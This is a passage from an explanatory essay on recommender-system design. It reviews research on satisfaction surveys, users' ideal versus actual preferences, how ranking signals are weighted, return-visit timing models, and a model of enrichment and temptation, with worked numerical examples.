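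However, the method can use rewards other than listening. A platform could ask a random sample of people, a month after they found a show, whether they were glad they had, and learn which early behavior predicts a yes. It could then act on likely regret or gratitude within days of a show's release.

### Finding out where engagement misleads

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan use their two-selves model to show how engagement can rise while value to the user falls. They propose using surveys to find the kinds of content where this happens. A platform could then keep relying on engagement for everything else.

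Suppose surveys show that people who watch more of a cooking video rate it higher, but the longest sessions of short clips get the lowest ratings. The platform could keep the weight on viewing time for cooking videos and lower it for clips. It could also use the ratings to help set the two temptation values in the correction that Agan and colleagues propose.

This use of surveys needs far fewer answers than predicting individual responses does. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1, then 10,000 independent answers about one kind of content give its average rating to within about 0.02 points (95% margin of error). The platform can therefore measure precisely how much long sessions of clips disappoint people on average, even if the model with a correlation of 0.2 is still poor at predicting what one person thinks of one clip.

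People who watch clips for hours may already be tired or unhappy, so the clips may not be the cause of their low average ratings. To find out, a platform could show fewer clips to a random group of users and compare their session ratings with those of other users. Averages also hide exceptions, such as people who plan to watch an hour of clips and are glad afterwards that they did.

### How surveys can be gamed

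Random sampling makes surveys much harder for creators and organized groups to manipulate than likes or reports. A creator can ask every viewer for a like but can't choose who gets a survey. Fans can't volunteer to take one, and a campaign for five-star ratings would reach mostly people who are never surveyed.

This protection applies more to the survey answers than to the predictions of them. Facebook's model takes predicted engagement as an input, so a creator who artificially raises likes may also raise the predicted survey answer. Platforms can detect this by surveying more viewers of videos whose predicted satisfaction has risen suddenly and checking whether the real answers have risen too.

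Random sampling does not stop a platform from skewing a survey, because the platform still chooses the question, the delay and the population it samples. It could pick a delay that makes the results look better, or survey only people who are still active after a redesign. Cunningham and colleagues note that a company can also try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question whose answers justify a controversial change. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company settled on asking whether posts were "good for the world" this way, because the answers correlated with other measures of misinformation.

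If that is true, the question may still have been useful. An internal Facebook analysis found that posts with very high reach were less likely than average to be rated "good for the world" and more likely to be rated "bad for the world". Researchers also routinely check new questions against established measures. But if a company selects a question because its answers agree with a policy, it can't present those answers as independent evidence that users support the policy.

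The same caution applies to Retentive Relevance, since Meta's researchers built that question to predict return visits. A company that wants to show its feed serves reflective interest should fix both the question and the delay in advance, and publish them with the response rate. It should also ask a separate random group a second question that is not used in ranking. If predicted satisfaction and answers to the ranking question both rise while answers to the second question stay flat, the feed has probably become better at getting good answers to the ranking question without becoming better for its users.

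## Asking people what they would ideally want to see

If someone hopes to learn Spanish but gets a feed of celebrity clips, the platform won't learn of that goal by surveying them about each clip, even if they answer honestly. The platform could find out by asking for their ideal preferences, meaning how much they say they would ideally want an item, as opposed to how much they actually want it.

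### An experiment with two recommenders

In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) built one recommender for actual preferences and another for ideal ones, then compared how people felt about the results.

To train the models, the researchers had 898 people rate 52 social media posts linking to news articles. For each post, people used 100-point sliders to show how likely they would be to read the article now and to save it for later. They also answered "How much do you ACTUALLY want to read this article?" and "How much would you IDEALLY want to read this article?" The researchers set aside ten articles as possible recommendations. For each one, they trained one model to predict the "actually" answer and another to predict the "ideally" answer, using only a person's "read now" and "save for later" ratings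 of the other 42 posts.

In the main experiment, 6,488 new people rated those 42 posts. Each person was then recommended one of the ten articles, either the one with the highest predicted actual preference, the one with the highest predicted ideal preference, or a random one. They gave their opinion of the recommendation and chose whether to read it or an article drawn at random from the ten. Everyone then read and rated the recommended article, whatever they had chosen.

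Both recommenders beat random selection on every measure. To compare them with each other, the researchers looked at the 2,504 people for whom the two picked different articles. The ideal recommender was more likely to pick personal finance tips, for example, while the actual recommender was more likely to pick a story about a paternity scandal.

| Measure (1 to 7 unless marked) | Actual | Ideal |
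|---|---|---|
| Chose the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Liked reading it | 4.12 | 3.77 |
| Found the recommendation helpful | 3.83 | 4.32 |
| Expected the recommendation to make them better off | 3.37 | 4.06 |
| Felt better off after reading | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Thought the company had their best interest at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
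| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

All ten differences were statistically significant and in the direction the researchers had predicted. They had also expected the actual recommender to leave people more likely to read similar articles in future, but it didn't. Among people who had to read a recommendation they had turned down, the ideal article did better on this question by 0.27 points, so some people may warm to articles they wouldn't have picked.

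The results that matter most to companies are the weakest. The gap in willingness to use the service again was only 0.18 points, and the prices were hypothetical. Almost half the people in a pilot study said they would pay nothing.

### How far the result goes

Participants had to read something, so they chose between the recommendation and a lottery. Even so, 60% of those offered their predicted ideal article preferred the lottery. A recommendation helps only the people who accept it, and on a real feed participants could also have scrolled past.

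A rough calculation shows why the ideal recommender's higher ratings don't settle which recommender does more good. Suppose 100 people get each kind of recommendation, only those who choose the article read it, and each point above the bottom of the scale counts as a benefit. On feeling better off, the ideal recommender produces 40 × 2.91 ≈ 116 points and the actual recommender 52 × 2.20 ≈ 114. On time well spent, the actual recommender leads by 149 to 130. But people who decline an article do something else, and if they would rate that activity 3 out of 7 for time well spent, only points above 3 count as a gain. The ideal recommender then leads by 50 to 45. The calculation assumes that people who chose an article rated it no higher than people who didn't, which is probably wrong.

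The actual recommender was also a weak comparison. In the training data, its picks scored only 4.4 points higher than the ideal recommender's on how much people actually wanted to read them, while the ideal recommender's picks scored 14.8 points higher on how much people ideally wanted to read them. So in this experiment, recommending what people ideally wanted meant giving up little of what they actually wanted. A platform with years of someone's clicks could find far more tempting articles, and people might then reject the ideal ones much more often. The researchers also chose the ten articles partly because they produced large gaps between actual and ideal preferences, and most items in a feed probably produce smaller gaps.

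The word "ideally" may have prompted people to give the answer they thought the researchers wanted. This affects only the training data, since people in the main experiment never saw the question. Those who saw it answered both questions about every article, with the key words in capitals, which encourages people to give different answers to the two. The ideal model may therefore have learned partly what people think they ought to read. The final ratings have a similar weakness, because people who have just read finance tips know that the socially approved answer is that reading them made them better off. Nobody checked whether readers remembered the tips or saved any money.

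One article is also very little exposure. A person can be glad to read one piece on pensions but tired of the subject a few days later. Morewedge (2024) warns in *Why Algorithm-Generated Recommendations Fall Short* that a feed tuned entirely to what people think they should watch could kill demand.

### Curating a feed for someone else

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) asked 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who used social media for news to design a feed for an invented person. They chose an invented person to reduce the pressure on participants to look good.

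The study began with a survey in which participants had one minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts and react as they normally would. They then saw eight different posts of the same kinds and divided ten coins among them according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to posts from high-quality sources, but they hadn't engaged more with such sources than with low-quality ones. The researchers defined quality largely by outside ratings of news sources. They deliberately left out four people who showed no gap between what they engaged with and what they wanted, so the study can't show how common that gap is.

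In interviews lasting about an hour, each participant picked one of three personas: a liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a young conservative. They arranged posts from a set of 15 into a feed for that persona, left out any they didn't want and explained their choices aloud. The feeds they made differed from a ranking by total engagement more than random orderings did. The top posts came from more trustworthy sources, and the mix of political views was about as broad. Eleven participants mentioned accuracy as a value, and five mentioned entertainment.

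Designing for a persona removes the temptation to flatter oneself, but it also means participants are choosing for someone else. One participant removed a dark story because "I don't think they need to deal with something like this". A considerate teacher might make the same choice, but plenty of people would pick something darker for themselves. The method is better suited to finding out what young adults think a good news feed is like than what any of them wants to read.

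The ten coins may be more useful than the 100-point slider, which lets a person give every worthy article 90. Spending more coins on science leaves fewer for something else, so the answer is closer to a choice. Participants' coin allocations were also closer to the feeds they later built than to the engagement ranking.

### From a goal to a feed

Rating articles one at a time is a clumsy way to express "I want to learn Spanish" or "I want to know what's going on in my town". To act on a goal like that, a platform has to get the person to state it clearly, store it in a usable form, find items that help with it, and detect when it changes.

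People are bad at the first step when left alone with a text box. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 400 Americans describe a feed they would like. A language model then interviewed half of them about the feed's purpose, topics, and qualities such as tone. After each answer, these participants marked the preference as mild, ordinary or essential. The other half wrote a second description with better instructions but no interviewer. Software built a feed from each description, drawing from 20,000 posts on the social network Bluesky.

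Of the people interviewed, 48% preferred the resulting feed to the one from their first description, 29% preferred the first feed and 23% had no preference. Better instructions alone made no reliable difference. One participant had asked for news about "my community". When the interviewer asked which city or region that meant, the participant said northeast Ohio, and the new feed replaced irrelevant weather alerts with local stories. But the interview could also make a request too narrow. A Star Wars fan got fewer Star Wars posts afterward because the extra requirements had diluted the most important one.

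People who took the interview rated the feed from their first description lower than the other group rated theirs. Popowski and colleagues suggest that reflection made them more exacting. That may be a good thing, but it means the interview helped form the preferences it was meant to record.

Storing preferences as plain text lets people read and correct them. The interview produced a written description with examples of posts to rank high, rank low or exclude. The software first discarded irrelevant posts, then scored the rest against the description. When a single step did both, posts on a forbidden topic could still score well for having the right tone.

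A goal such as learning a language also needs items in a sensible order. Ekstrand and Willemsen pointed to an energy-saving recommender that used a Rasch scale, which places people's ability and the difficulty of tasks on the same line. In its standard form, the chance that a person with ability θ manages a task of difficulty b is:

P(success) = e^(θ − b) / (1 + e^(θ − b))

Suppose a learner has a Spanish ability of 1. They would have a 73% chance of following the story in a cartoon with a difficulty of 0, and a 12% chance of following a news broadcast with a difficulty of 3. Both match the topic "Spanish", but only the cartoon would be much use to the learner this month. Another suggestion is to match recommendations to how far along a person is. Someone who is only thinking about learning Spanish may need a reason to start, while someone who has started needs the next lesson.

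The fullest test of keeping a feed in line with stated preferences comes from Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), who describe a browser extension for YouTube Shorts in *Compass*. It works in five steps:

1. The user names a topic and marks it "See More" or "Avoid", and a language model turns the name into a list of relevant kinds of video.
2. The extension compares each upcoming video with the list before the user reaches it.
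3. When a match is uncertain, it asks the user about that video and updates the list.
4. If fewer than 6% of videos over 48 hours match a "See More" topic, it searches for suitable videos and simulates watching and liking them in a background tab, so that YouTube recommends more.
5. If that doesn't work, it inserts matching videos into the feed itself. It removes videos on "Avoid" topics before they appear.

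Fifteen people used YouTube Shorts for up to five half-hour sessions over ten days. Eight had the full extension, and seven had a version where they had to open a separate page to change their preferences or realign the feed. With the full extension, 49.3% of the feed matched what people had asked to see more of, compared with 20.3% in the other group. People with the full extension revised their preferences 11.5 times on average, compared with 0.14 times in the other group, where one person forgot the extension existed.

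The full system's users also rated their time as better spent, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and with 15 participants only a large difference would have been. So the study shows that software can keep a feed close to what people request, but not whether they benefit from it. Most participants asked for topics, such as Beatles history or New York restaurants. They rarely mentioned issues such as compulsive use, although a person's most important goal for a feed might be to stop using it by a certain time.

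Larger platforms can also run out of good matches. *CLEAR* (2026) describes a system that stores Instagram users' declared interests as text. When the system began choosing which interests needed new posts, instead of refreshing the posts for every interest on a fixed schedule, the number of interests with a matching post that the user watched for at least three seconds rose by 8.3%. Watching for three seconds shows that a post reached the user, but it is little evidence that it helped them.

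Some goals are also temporary. Someone planning a trip to Lisbon wants restaurant tips only until the flight home, and a feed should stop showing them after that. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), a set of tests for personalized AI systems, includes a test of whether a system uses a short-term interest while it lasts and then drops it. For goals with no natural end, the simplest approach is to ask every month or two whether the person still has them.

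### Whose ideals are they?

Someone who says they would ideally read more foreign news may mean it, or may just be repeating what educated people are supposed to say. If they are repeating it, a feed built on their answer would show them what other people think they should read.

The case for trusting people's stated ideals draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who distinguished the desires people have from the desires they want to have. A smoker can crave a cigarette and wish the craving would go away. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) applies this distinction to feeds. Viewing time can't show whether people endorse their desire to watch something, so on this view their stated ideals are better evidence than their clicks of which desires are truly their own.

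Brown's example of a divided person is a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents and really wants to paint. The example supports the other side equally well. In a survey at 20, she might have sincerely answered that she would ideally become a lawyer. Brown also imagines that the lawyer's wish to paint took shape only when a colleague asked whether she had always seen herself practicing law, which fits research suggesting that people construct some preferences when asked about them.

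In the training data from the experiment by Khambatta and colleagues, a personalized pick beat the single most popular article by 6.6 points on actual preferences but by only 3.2 points on ideal ones. People's ideals were apparently more alike than their wants, which would make sense if they had picked up their ideals from the same places. But ideals would also be alike if some things are good for nearly everyone, such as advice about money, which most adults could probably use.

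A more radical objection is that there may be no true preference to find. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticize economists for assuming that beneath our psychological mistakes, each of us has an inner rational self with consistent wishes. Other economists reply that they can correct for mistakes without assuming this. Recommender designers probably don't need to settle the dispute. They can look for an amount of Spanish in a person's feed that the person will still approve of next month, even if no single amount is correct.

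Where an ideal came from therefore matters less than whether the person still wants to follow it after trying it. People learn nearly all their ideals from somebody, and Brown argues that advice from friends and family helps people understand themselves. A platform could add the foreign news for a month, show the person what it replaced and ask whether to keep it, cut it back or drop it. Someone who drops it with relief has learned that the ideal wasn't theirs, or that it was but wasn't worth what they gave up for it. The platform shouldn't make that judgment on its own, because it has a financial interest in deciding that any ideal that reduces viewing is inauthentic.

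Asking people what they want also can't reveal what they don't yet know about themselves. Brown cites Ellie House, a BBC journalist who realized she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines and bisexual characters. She is unlikely to have asked for them, which is a good reason for any feed to include some things its users didn't ask for.

### How people, creators and platforms can game stated ideals

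Users can easily flatter themselves when a question doesn't make them give anything up. The coins help, and so would a simpler trade-off, such as "ten more minutes of Spanish and ten fewer of comedy". Goals, like saves, are also better evidence when they are private.

Creators can make content that looks educational but teaches little. The *Compass* extension judges a video from its title, description, tags and similar details, plus three still images, because a slower check would delay the feed. A clip called "Learn Spanish in your sleep" would match a goal of learning a language. Viewers may also miss the problem, since a confident clip can make them feel they have learned something. Two participants in Kim and colleagues' study wanted an educational, trustworthy feed but couldn't tell which sources were reliable, and ended up choosing the attention-grabbing posts that an engagement ranking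 would have picked.

To catch such content, a platform has to check results as well as users' impressions. It could ask a small sample of Spanish learners a week later what a phrase from the clip means, or see whether they can now follow harder videos. For local news, it could ask users whether a story had helped them decide or do anything. If learners rate a clip highly but remember none of it, the clip shouldn't get credit for serving their goal. Entertainment that isn't presented as teaching shouldn't have to pass this test.

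Platforms can steer the answers by choosing what to offer. *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026) reports a laboratory study with 28 people in which one system summarized a person's feed and offered options to click. Its users typed a median of 0 characters, compared with 73 for people who had to start a chat themselves. The options made answering much easier, but most people answered in words the system had written. *Compass* suggests new preferences based partly on what people have been watching, so someone who taps "add" without thinking can turn something they were only tempted to watch into a stated ideal. Kim and colleagues worry that sliders for fixed values could similarly nudge people toward what the designers consider a good feed.

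A company that earns money from shopping could include "home inspiration" and "style ideas" in its list of suggested goals but leave out "fewer things to buy". It would be safer to ask an open question before showing any options, and to give goals in a person's own words more weight than suggestions they accepted with one tap. The company could also show different lists to random groups of users. If the groups report very different ideals, the answers depend too heavily on the list to guide the ranking.

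## Combining the signals in one ranking score

A feed has to put items in one order, so a platform that collects saves, comments, survey answers and stated goals must combine them into a single ranking score. Small differences in the weights can change the order. In the earlier example, a survey prediction with a weight of 0.2 put a post about housing ahead of a funny clip. With a weight of 0.1, the clip would have stayed ahead, with a score of 0.29 to the post's 0.27. The order flips at a weight of about 0.17, and the predictions don't determine whether the weight should be higher or lower than that.

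### Weights chosen by hand

*Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) reports that employees usually pick the weights using experiments, user surveys and their own judgment. Employees can test only a few combinations, since even six weights with five possible values each allow 15,625. Cunningham and colleagues note that a full ranking formula often has hundreds of further terms and adjustments.

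Poorly chosen weights can do a lot of damage. When Facebook added emoji reactions such as "love" and "angry", it gave each of them five times the weight of a like. Internal evidence later showed that the high weight on "angry" had led to more misinformation, toxicity and low-quality content. The rule of thumb that deliberate actions deserve more weight wouldn't have prevented this, because it would also have favored reactions over likes. Staff at the 2024 workshop gave "a reaction vs a like" as an example of higher effort.

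### Trusting one signal to interpret the rest

Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, infer the weights instead of setting them by hand. They pick one rare behavior whose meaning seems clear, called the anchor, and use it to work out how strongly every other behavior indicates value. They tried this on Twitter with notifications that recommend tweets. Their anchor was tapping the "See less often" button, and they assumed that nobody does this on a notification they value.

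Suppose that people who click on a notification they don't value tap "See less often" 2% of the time, while people who value it never do. If the rate among people who clicked and also replied is only 0.2%, then about a tenth of them didn't value the notification, because a tenth of 2% is 0.2%. A reply after a click therefore indicates value with a probability of about 90%. The general formula for people who have clicked is:

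P(valued, given a behavior) = 1 − (tap rate among people who did it) / (tap rate among people who don't value the item)

The platform can't observe the 2% because it doesn't know who valued what. Milli and colleagues estimated it by comparing notifications sent at random with ones Twitter's algorithm chose. They assumed that people valued none of the random ones and half of the chosen ones, so clicks on the random ones showed how often people click on things they don't value. They warn that the method is rough, because an algorithm trained to get clicks can raise clicks without raising value.

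The method also needs a map of which behaviors depend on which, known as a Bayesian network. For example, a person has to open a tweet before replying to it. An early map produced absurd results, in which most behaviors made it less likely that the person valued the tweet. The researchers realized that people often click on a notification to see what it is before tapping "See less often", which made clicking look like a sign of dislike. Adding this link to the map changed the estimates a great deal:

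| Behavior | P(valued) without the link | P(valued) with the link |
|---|---|---|
| Clicking | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Watching a video | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| Lingering over 6 seconds | 0.26 | 0.80 |
| Replying | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| Retweeting | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Lingering over 20 seconds | 0.30 | 0.99 |

The model can also account for combinations of behaviors, which a weighted sum can't. A long stay in the app indicated value with a probability of 0.91 if the person had entered by opening the notification on their phone's home screen, but 0.64 if they were already in the app when they clicked on it, since they might have stayed anyway. A platform could train its ranking model to predict this probability for each new item, instead of predicting actions and weighting them.

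The weakness of "See less often" as an anchor is that people tap it on things that annoy or bore them. Someone who enjoys two hours of clips and regrets them the next day may never tap it, so the model would count the clips as valued. Lingering for more than 20 seconds scored higher than replying, although lingering takes no decision. A better anchor for reflective interest would be a "no" when people are asked the next day whether they were glad to have seen the item. But the method assumes that the anchor means the same thing whatever else the person did, and a "no" might partly reflect guilt about how long they had stayed.

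Milli and colleagues didn't compare their estimates with survey answers or test recommendations based on those estimates. They reasonably chose not to judge the method by engagement, and checked whether the order of the behaviors made sense. That check is weak evidence for the method, because they had revised the map after an earlier version gave an order that didn't make sense.

### Noise and creators' tactics

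Even if a platform knew exactly how well each behavior reflects value, it shouldn't set the weights by that alone. Milli, Pierson and Garg add two considerations: how noisy the predictions are and how easily creators can manipulate the behavior. In their model, two creators compete for the top place in one user's feed, and the user would value one of the items more on reflection. A behavior is faithful to value if the user is much more likely to do it with the better item. Its variance measures how much the prediction would change if the platform trained its software on a different sample of data. The best weights for the user follow a simple rule:

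Weight ∝ faithfulness / variance

Suppose a predicted survey answer has a faithfulness of 1 and a variance of 4, while a predicted click has 0.5 for both. The survey answer is twice as faithful, but it gets a weight of 1/4 = 0.25 and the click gets 0.5/0.5 = 1. The model also gives the chance that the better item ranks first:

| Rule | Survey weight | Click weight | Better item ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
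| Clicks only | 0 | 1 | 69% |
| Faithfulness alone | 1 | 0.5 | 67% |
| Faithfulness divided by variance | 0.25 | 1 | 73% |

A platform that gives survey predictions too much weight can do slightly worse than one that ignores surveys. The platform can fix this by collecting more answers, which lowers the variance of the predictions and justifies giving them more weight.

A platform can estimate a behavior's faithfulness by asking people which items they valued, then subtracting the behavior's rate on the other items from its rate on the valued ones. If people save 5% of the posts they value and 1% of the others, saving has a faithfulness of 0.04. If they reply to 4% and 3%, replying has a faithfulness of 0.01. These averages can hide differences between items. People may click more often on the better of two recipes, but also click more often on a celebrity scandal than on either. In simulations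 by Milli and colleagues, the rule gave nearly the best weights when all the valued items attracted each behavior equally, but not when the items differed.

In the model, each of the two creators puts effort into provoking a behavior in proportion to its weight divided by how hard it is to manipulate. If replies and saves are equally easy to provoke and replies have twice the weight, creators put twice as much effort into replies. Manipulation is equally hard for both creators, so they make the same effort and the user sees the same ranking as if neither had tried, but the creators have wasted their work. The best weights for users therefore don't depend on how easy a behavior is to manipulate, while the best weights for creators favor behaviors that are hard to manipulate.

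The conclusion about users is too reassuring. A company that produces comment bait all day can provoke replies with less effort than a retired teacher who posts about birds, so its posts would rank above hers. The model also treats each item's value as fixed, but leaving out an ingredient to attract questions makes a recipe worse. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that the result would fail if creators' effort improved their items, and it fails for the same reason if the effort makes them worse. Leaked Facebook documents described political parties in Europe that felt an algorithm change had forced them to be more negative, so the change affected the content of the messages voters saw as well as their order.

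Creators gain the most from manipulation when predictions are moderately noisy. When predictions are very noisy, the ranking depends on luck, and when they are very precise, the better item ranks higher anyway, so manipulation helps less in both cases.

Milli and colleagues tested the rule on a dataset of about 70 million web links shared on Facebook. They used links from 2017 and six reactions: like, love, haha, wow, sad and angry. They counted a "love" as one unit of value and set the value of every other reaction by how closely it correlated with "love". They used each month's data to set the weights for ranking the next month's links. Dividing by variance moved weight from likes to "wow". The resulting ranking had more total value than one based on faithfulness alone or on Facebook's own weights. It also contained less misinformation and more links to high-quality sites.

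The improvement in accuracy and site quality is the more persuasive result, because the researchers hadn't built either into their definition of value. But a "love" is still a quick reaction, and nobody asked users what they thought of the links on reflection. The test also couldn't show how creators would respond. This is hard to measure because creators take time to adapt and they copy each other's tactics, so the researchers suggest interviewing them. An experiment on some creators would also affect the others, since they compete for the same viewers.

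### What the timing of return visits can show

In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024) infer value from when people come back rather than from what they do during a visit. The title refers to the popular distinction between fast, impulsive thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). The method assumes that a visit's momentary pull fades faster than its lasting value. An hour of clips might tempt someone to reopen the app within minutes, while a good documentary might bring them back days later.

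The mathematical tool is a Hawkes process, which seismologists use for earthquakes because each one temporarily makes others more likely. Here each visit temporarily makes another visit more likely:

Rate of visits = baseline + sum over past visits of [a₁b₁e^(−b₁s) + a₂b₂e^(−b₂s)]

In this formula, s is the time since a past visit. That visit directly triggers an average of a₁ extra visits through momentary pull and a₂ through lasting value. The two effects fade at rates b₁ and b₂, and b₁ has to be larger. Suppose time is in days and b₁ = 4 and b₂ = 1, the values in the researchers' simulations. Suppose also that a session of clips has a₁ = 0.4 and a₂ = 0.1, and a documentary has the reverse.

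| Time since the visit | Extra visits per day after clips | Extra visits per day after the documentary |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 1.70 | 0.80 |
| 1 day | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 2 days | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Each session directly leads to half an extra visit on average, so a platform that only counted returns would rate the sessions equally. They differ in when the extra visits happen. The researchers proved that, under their assumptions, enough data on visits will reveal both the fast and the slow effect of each kind of content. A platform can then rank items by the slow effect alone.

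The proof shows that software can separate a fast effect from a slow one, but not that the slow one is value, since an unwanted habit can last just as long. Agarwal and colleagues explicitly leave long-term addiction out of their model. The opposite error is also possible, since a video that teaches someone to fix a puncture may be very valuable but give them no reason to return.

The test used only simulated data. Ranking by the estimated slow effect gave the simulated user the highest possible value, while ranking by both effects together gave barely half as much once pull and value were even mildly opposed. When both effects faded at the same rate, the method could no longer separate them. In the experiment on fading rates, the software learned from more than a million visits by a single user. Someone who opened an app ten times a day would take about 280 years to make that many visits.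 Agarwal and colleagues suggest pooling data from similar users. The proof also assumes that what people see doesn't depend on when they visited before, but real recommenders constantly react to past visits.

Choosing what to recommend would require more than a perfect estimate of lasting value. Agarwal and colleagues point out that an item with good value and some pull may do more good over time than the most valuable item, because it brings the person back more often. They add that a platform aiming for daily active users could succeed through pull alone.

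### A model of enrichment and temptation

A person gets nothing from a film they never start. In *Recommendation and Temptation*, Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025) recall that the first DVD one of them ordered from Netflix was *Lawrence of Arabia*, which runs for nearly four hours. That author returned it unwatched four months later, and finally watched the film on a 15-hour flight, when there was little else to do.

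Their model builds on this story. Every item has some enrichment and some temptation, and both vary from person to person. Enrichment is whatever the person really wants from their viewing, so it can include pleasure. The person also has an outside option, meaning whatever they could do away from the platform, such as sleeping, studying or gambling. Each round works as follows:

1. The platform recommends one or more items, without knowing which outside option the person has at that moment.
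2. The person compares the items and the outside option by their choice scores, and picks the highest.
3. If they picked an item, they may rate it, and the rating depends on its feedback score.
4. The item they consumed leaves the pool, and the next round begins.

The two scores mix the same ingredients in different proportions:

Choice score = c × enrichment + (1 − c) × temptation

Feedback score = f × enrichment + (1 − f) × temptation

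The choice parameter c and the feedback parameter f lie between 0 and 1. The model assumes that f is larger than c, because people usually think more when they rate something than when they pick it.

The platform's objective is to maximize the total enrichment that the person can expect from everything they end up doing, on the platform or off it. If the worth of the outside option doesn't depend on how tempting it is, recommending one item gives:

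Expected enrichment = P(person picks the item) × item's enrichment + P(person leaves) × outside option's enrichment

Kleinberg and colleagues also include outside activities in their two-selves model, but they study how long a person stays. Anwar and colleagues study which item the person picks, and say their model suits YouTube and Netflix better than X or Facebook, where people have read a short post almost as soon as they see it.

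### A documentary, popular science and a cat video

Suppose a person's choice parameter is 0.25, so temptation counts three times as much as enrichment when they choose. The choice scores of their outside options follow a normal distribution with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2.

| | Documentary | Popular science | Cat video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| Temptation | 0 | 6 | 10 |
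| Choice score | 2.5 | 6 | 7.75 |
| Chance that the person picks it | 10.6% | 69.1% | 91.5% |
| Expected enrichment if the outside option is worth 2 | 2.8 | 4.8 | 1.1 |
| Expected enrichment if the outside option is worth 8 | 8.2 | 6.6 | 1.6 |

The documentary's choice score is 1.25 standard deviations below the average outside option, so the person picks it 10.6% of the time. If the outside option has an enrichment of 2, the documentary's expected enrichment is 0.106 × 10 + 0.894 × 2 ≈ 2.8. Popular science is less enriching, but the person is much more likely to watch it, so its expected enrichment is higher, at 4.8.

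If the outside option is worth 8, the documentary wins with a score of 8.2, mostly because it gets the person to leave. It wins whenever the outside option is worth more than about 5.3. So it might be best to show the same person popular science on an evening when they would otherwise gamble online, and the documentary when they should be studying for an exam.

Recommending nothing would give 2 in the first case and 8 in the second. The cat video is therefore worse than recommending nothing in both cases, and the documentary is only slightly better than nothing when the outside option is good. If the outside option were worth more than 10, recommending nothing would be better than all three.

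Longer lists can also do harm. If the platform shows popular science and the cat video together, the person never picks popular science, because the cat video always has the higher choice score. Expected enrichment falls from 4.8 to 1.1 in the first case. In a standard recommender, an extra option does little harm because people can ignore it.

The best outcome for this person would come from a more tempting documentary. If its makers raised its temptation from 0 to 6 without changing its enrichment, its choice score would be 7 and the person would pick it 84% of the time. Expected enrichment would rise to 8.7 or 9.7, depending on the outside option, which is far more than any choice among the original three items gives. The language app Duolingo takes the same approach, and its founder Luis von Ahn has given a talk on making learning as addictive as social media.

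### Why the platform can take one round at a time

Anwar and colleagues prove that a platform making many recommendations to the same person doesn't need to plan the whole sequence. The best strategy is "locally greedy", which means recommending the available item with the highest expected enrichment in the current round.

In the proof, recommending a list has the same effect as recommending only the item with the highest choice score, because people always pick that item. Any strategy is therefore a branching sequence of single recommendations, where the next one depends on whether the person accepted the last. Suppose an ideal strategy started with an item other than the greedy choice and was greedy afterward. If the greedy strategy would have reached that item later, moving it to its place in the greedy order doesn't reduce enrichment. If the greedy strategy would never have reached it,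 replacing it with the next greedy item gives at least as much enrichment. Repeating the argument for increasingly long sequences covers any number of rounds.

This works only because rounds barely affect each other in the model, where people don't get tired, develop new tastes or want a comedy after two documentaries. The proof also assumes the platform knows everything except which outside option the person has at that moment.

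### Estimating what the platform can't see

Real platforms don't observe enrichment or temptation, but they can see choices and ratings. If they know c and f, they can remove the temptation in much the same way as the correction that Agan and colleagues propose for fast and slow actions:

Enrichment = [(1 − c) × feedback score − (1 − f) × choice score] / (f − c)

With c = 0.25 and f = 0.75, the documentary has a choice score of 2.5 and a feedback score of 7.5. The formula gives its enrichment as (0.75 × 7.5 − 0.25 × 2.5) / 0.5 = 10, which is the true value. If the platform wrongly treated ratings as pure enrichment, it would estimate 7.5 for the documentary and 3.25 for the cat video, whose true enrichment is 1. If people rated things exactly as impulsively as they chose them, f − c would be zero and the platform could not recover enrichment from any amount of data.

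Anwar and colleagues propose estimating all the unknowns together. Their method describes each person and item with a few numbers for enrichment and a few for temptation. It adjusts these numbers, along with each person's c and f, to fit the ratings and choices as closely as possible. The outside option is the hardest part to estimate, because the platform's data show that a person left but not what they did next.

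| Unobserved quantity | Possible evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| An item's enrichment | Ratings and later survey answers | They can reflect guilt, or some of the temptation |
| An item's temptation | Choices that ratings don't explain | A good thumbnail or a free evening can also explain them |
| The person's c and f | How their choices differ from their ratings | Both may change with tiredness or the time of day |
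| How tempting the outside options are | How often people leave when they see various items | The platform has to assume a distribution, such as a normal one |
| How enriching the outside options are | Surveys about what people do off the platform | People may exaggerate how much they would have studied |

The method also assumes that an outside option's enrichment is unrelated to how tempting it is. This is convenient but can reverse the right answer. Suppose half the time the person's alternative is a gambling app, with a choice score of 7 and no enrichment, and half the time it is sleep, with a choice score of 3 and an enrichment of 8. Recommending nothing then gives an average enrichment of 4. Popular science has a choice score and an enrichment of 6, so the person always chooses gambling over it and always chooses it over sleep. The formula predicts 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 4 = 5, which makes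 recommending popular science look better than recommending nothing. The true figure is 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 0 = 3, which is worse than recommending nothing. A platform could reduce this error by estimating outside options separately for different times of day.

### Simulations and film ratings

Anwar and colleagues simulated 1,000 people, 250 items and 100 outside options. The typical person had a choice parameter of about 0.25 and a feedback parameter of about 0.75. Each person received 25 rounds of random recommendations, then 50 rounds of 15-item lists from one of five algorithms: the new algorithm, or ranking by enrichment alone, temptation alone, ratings or clicks.

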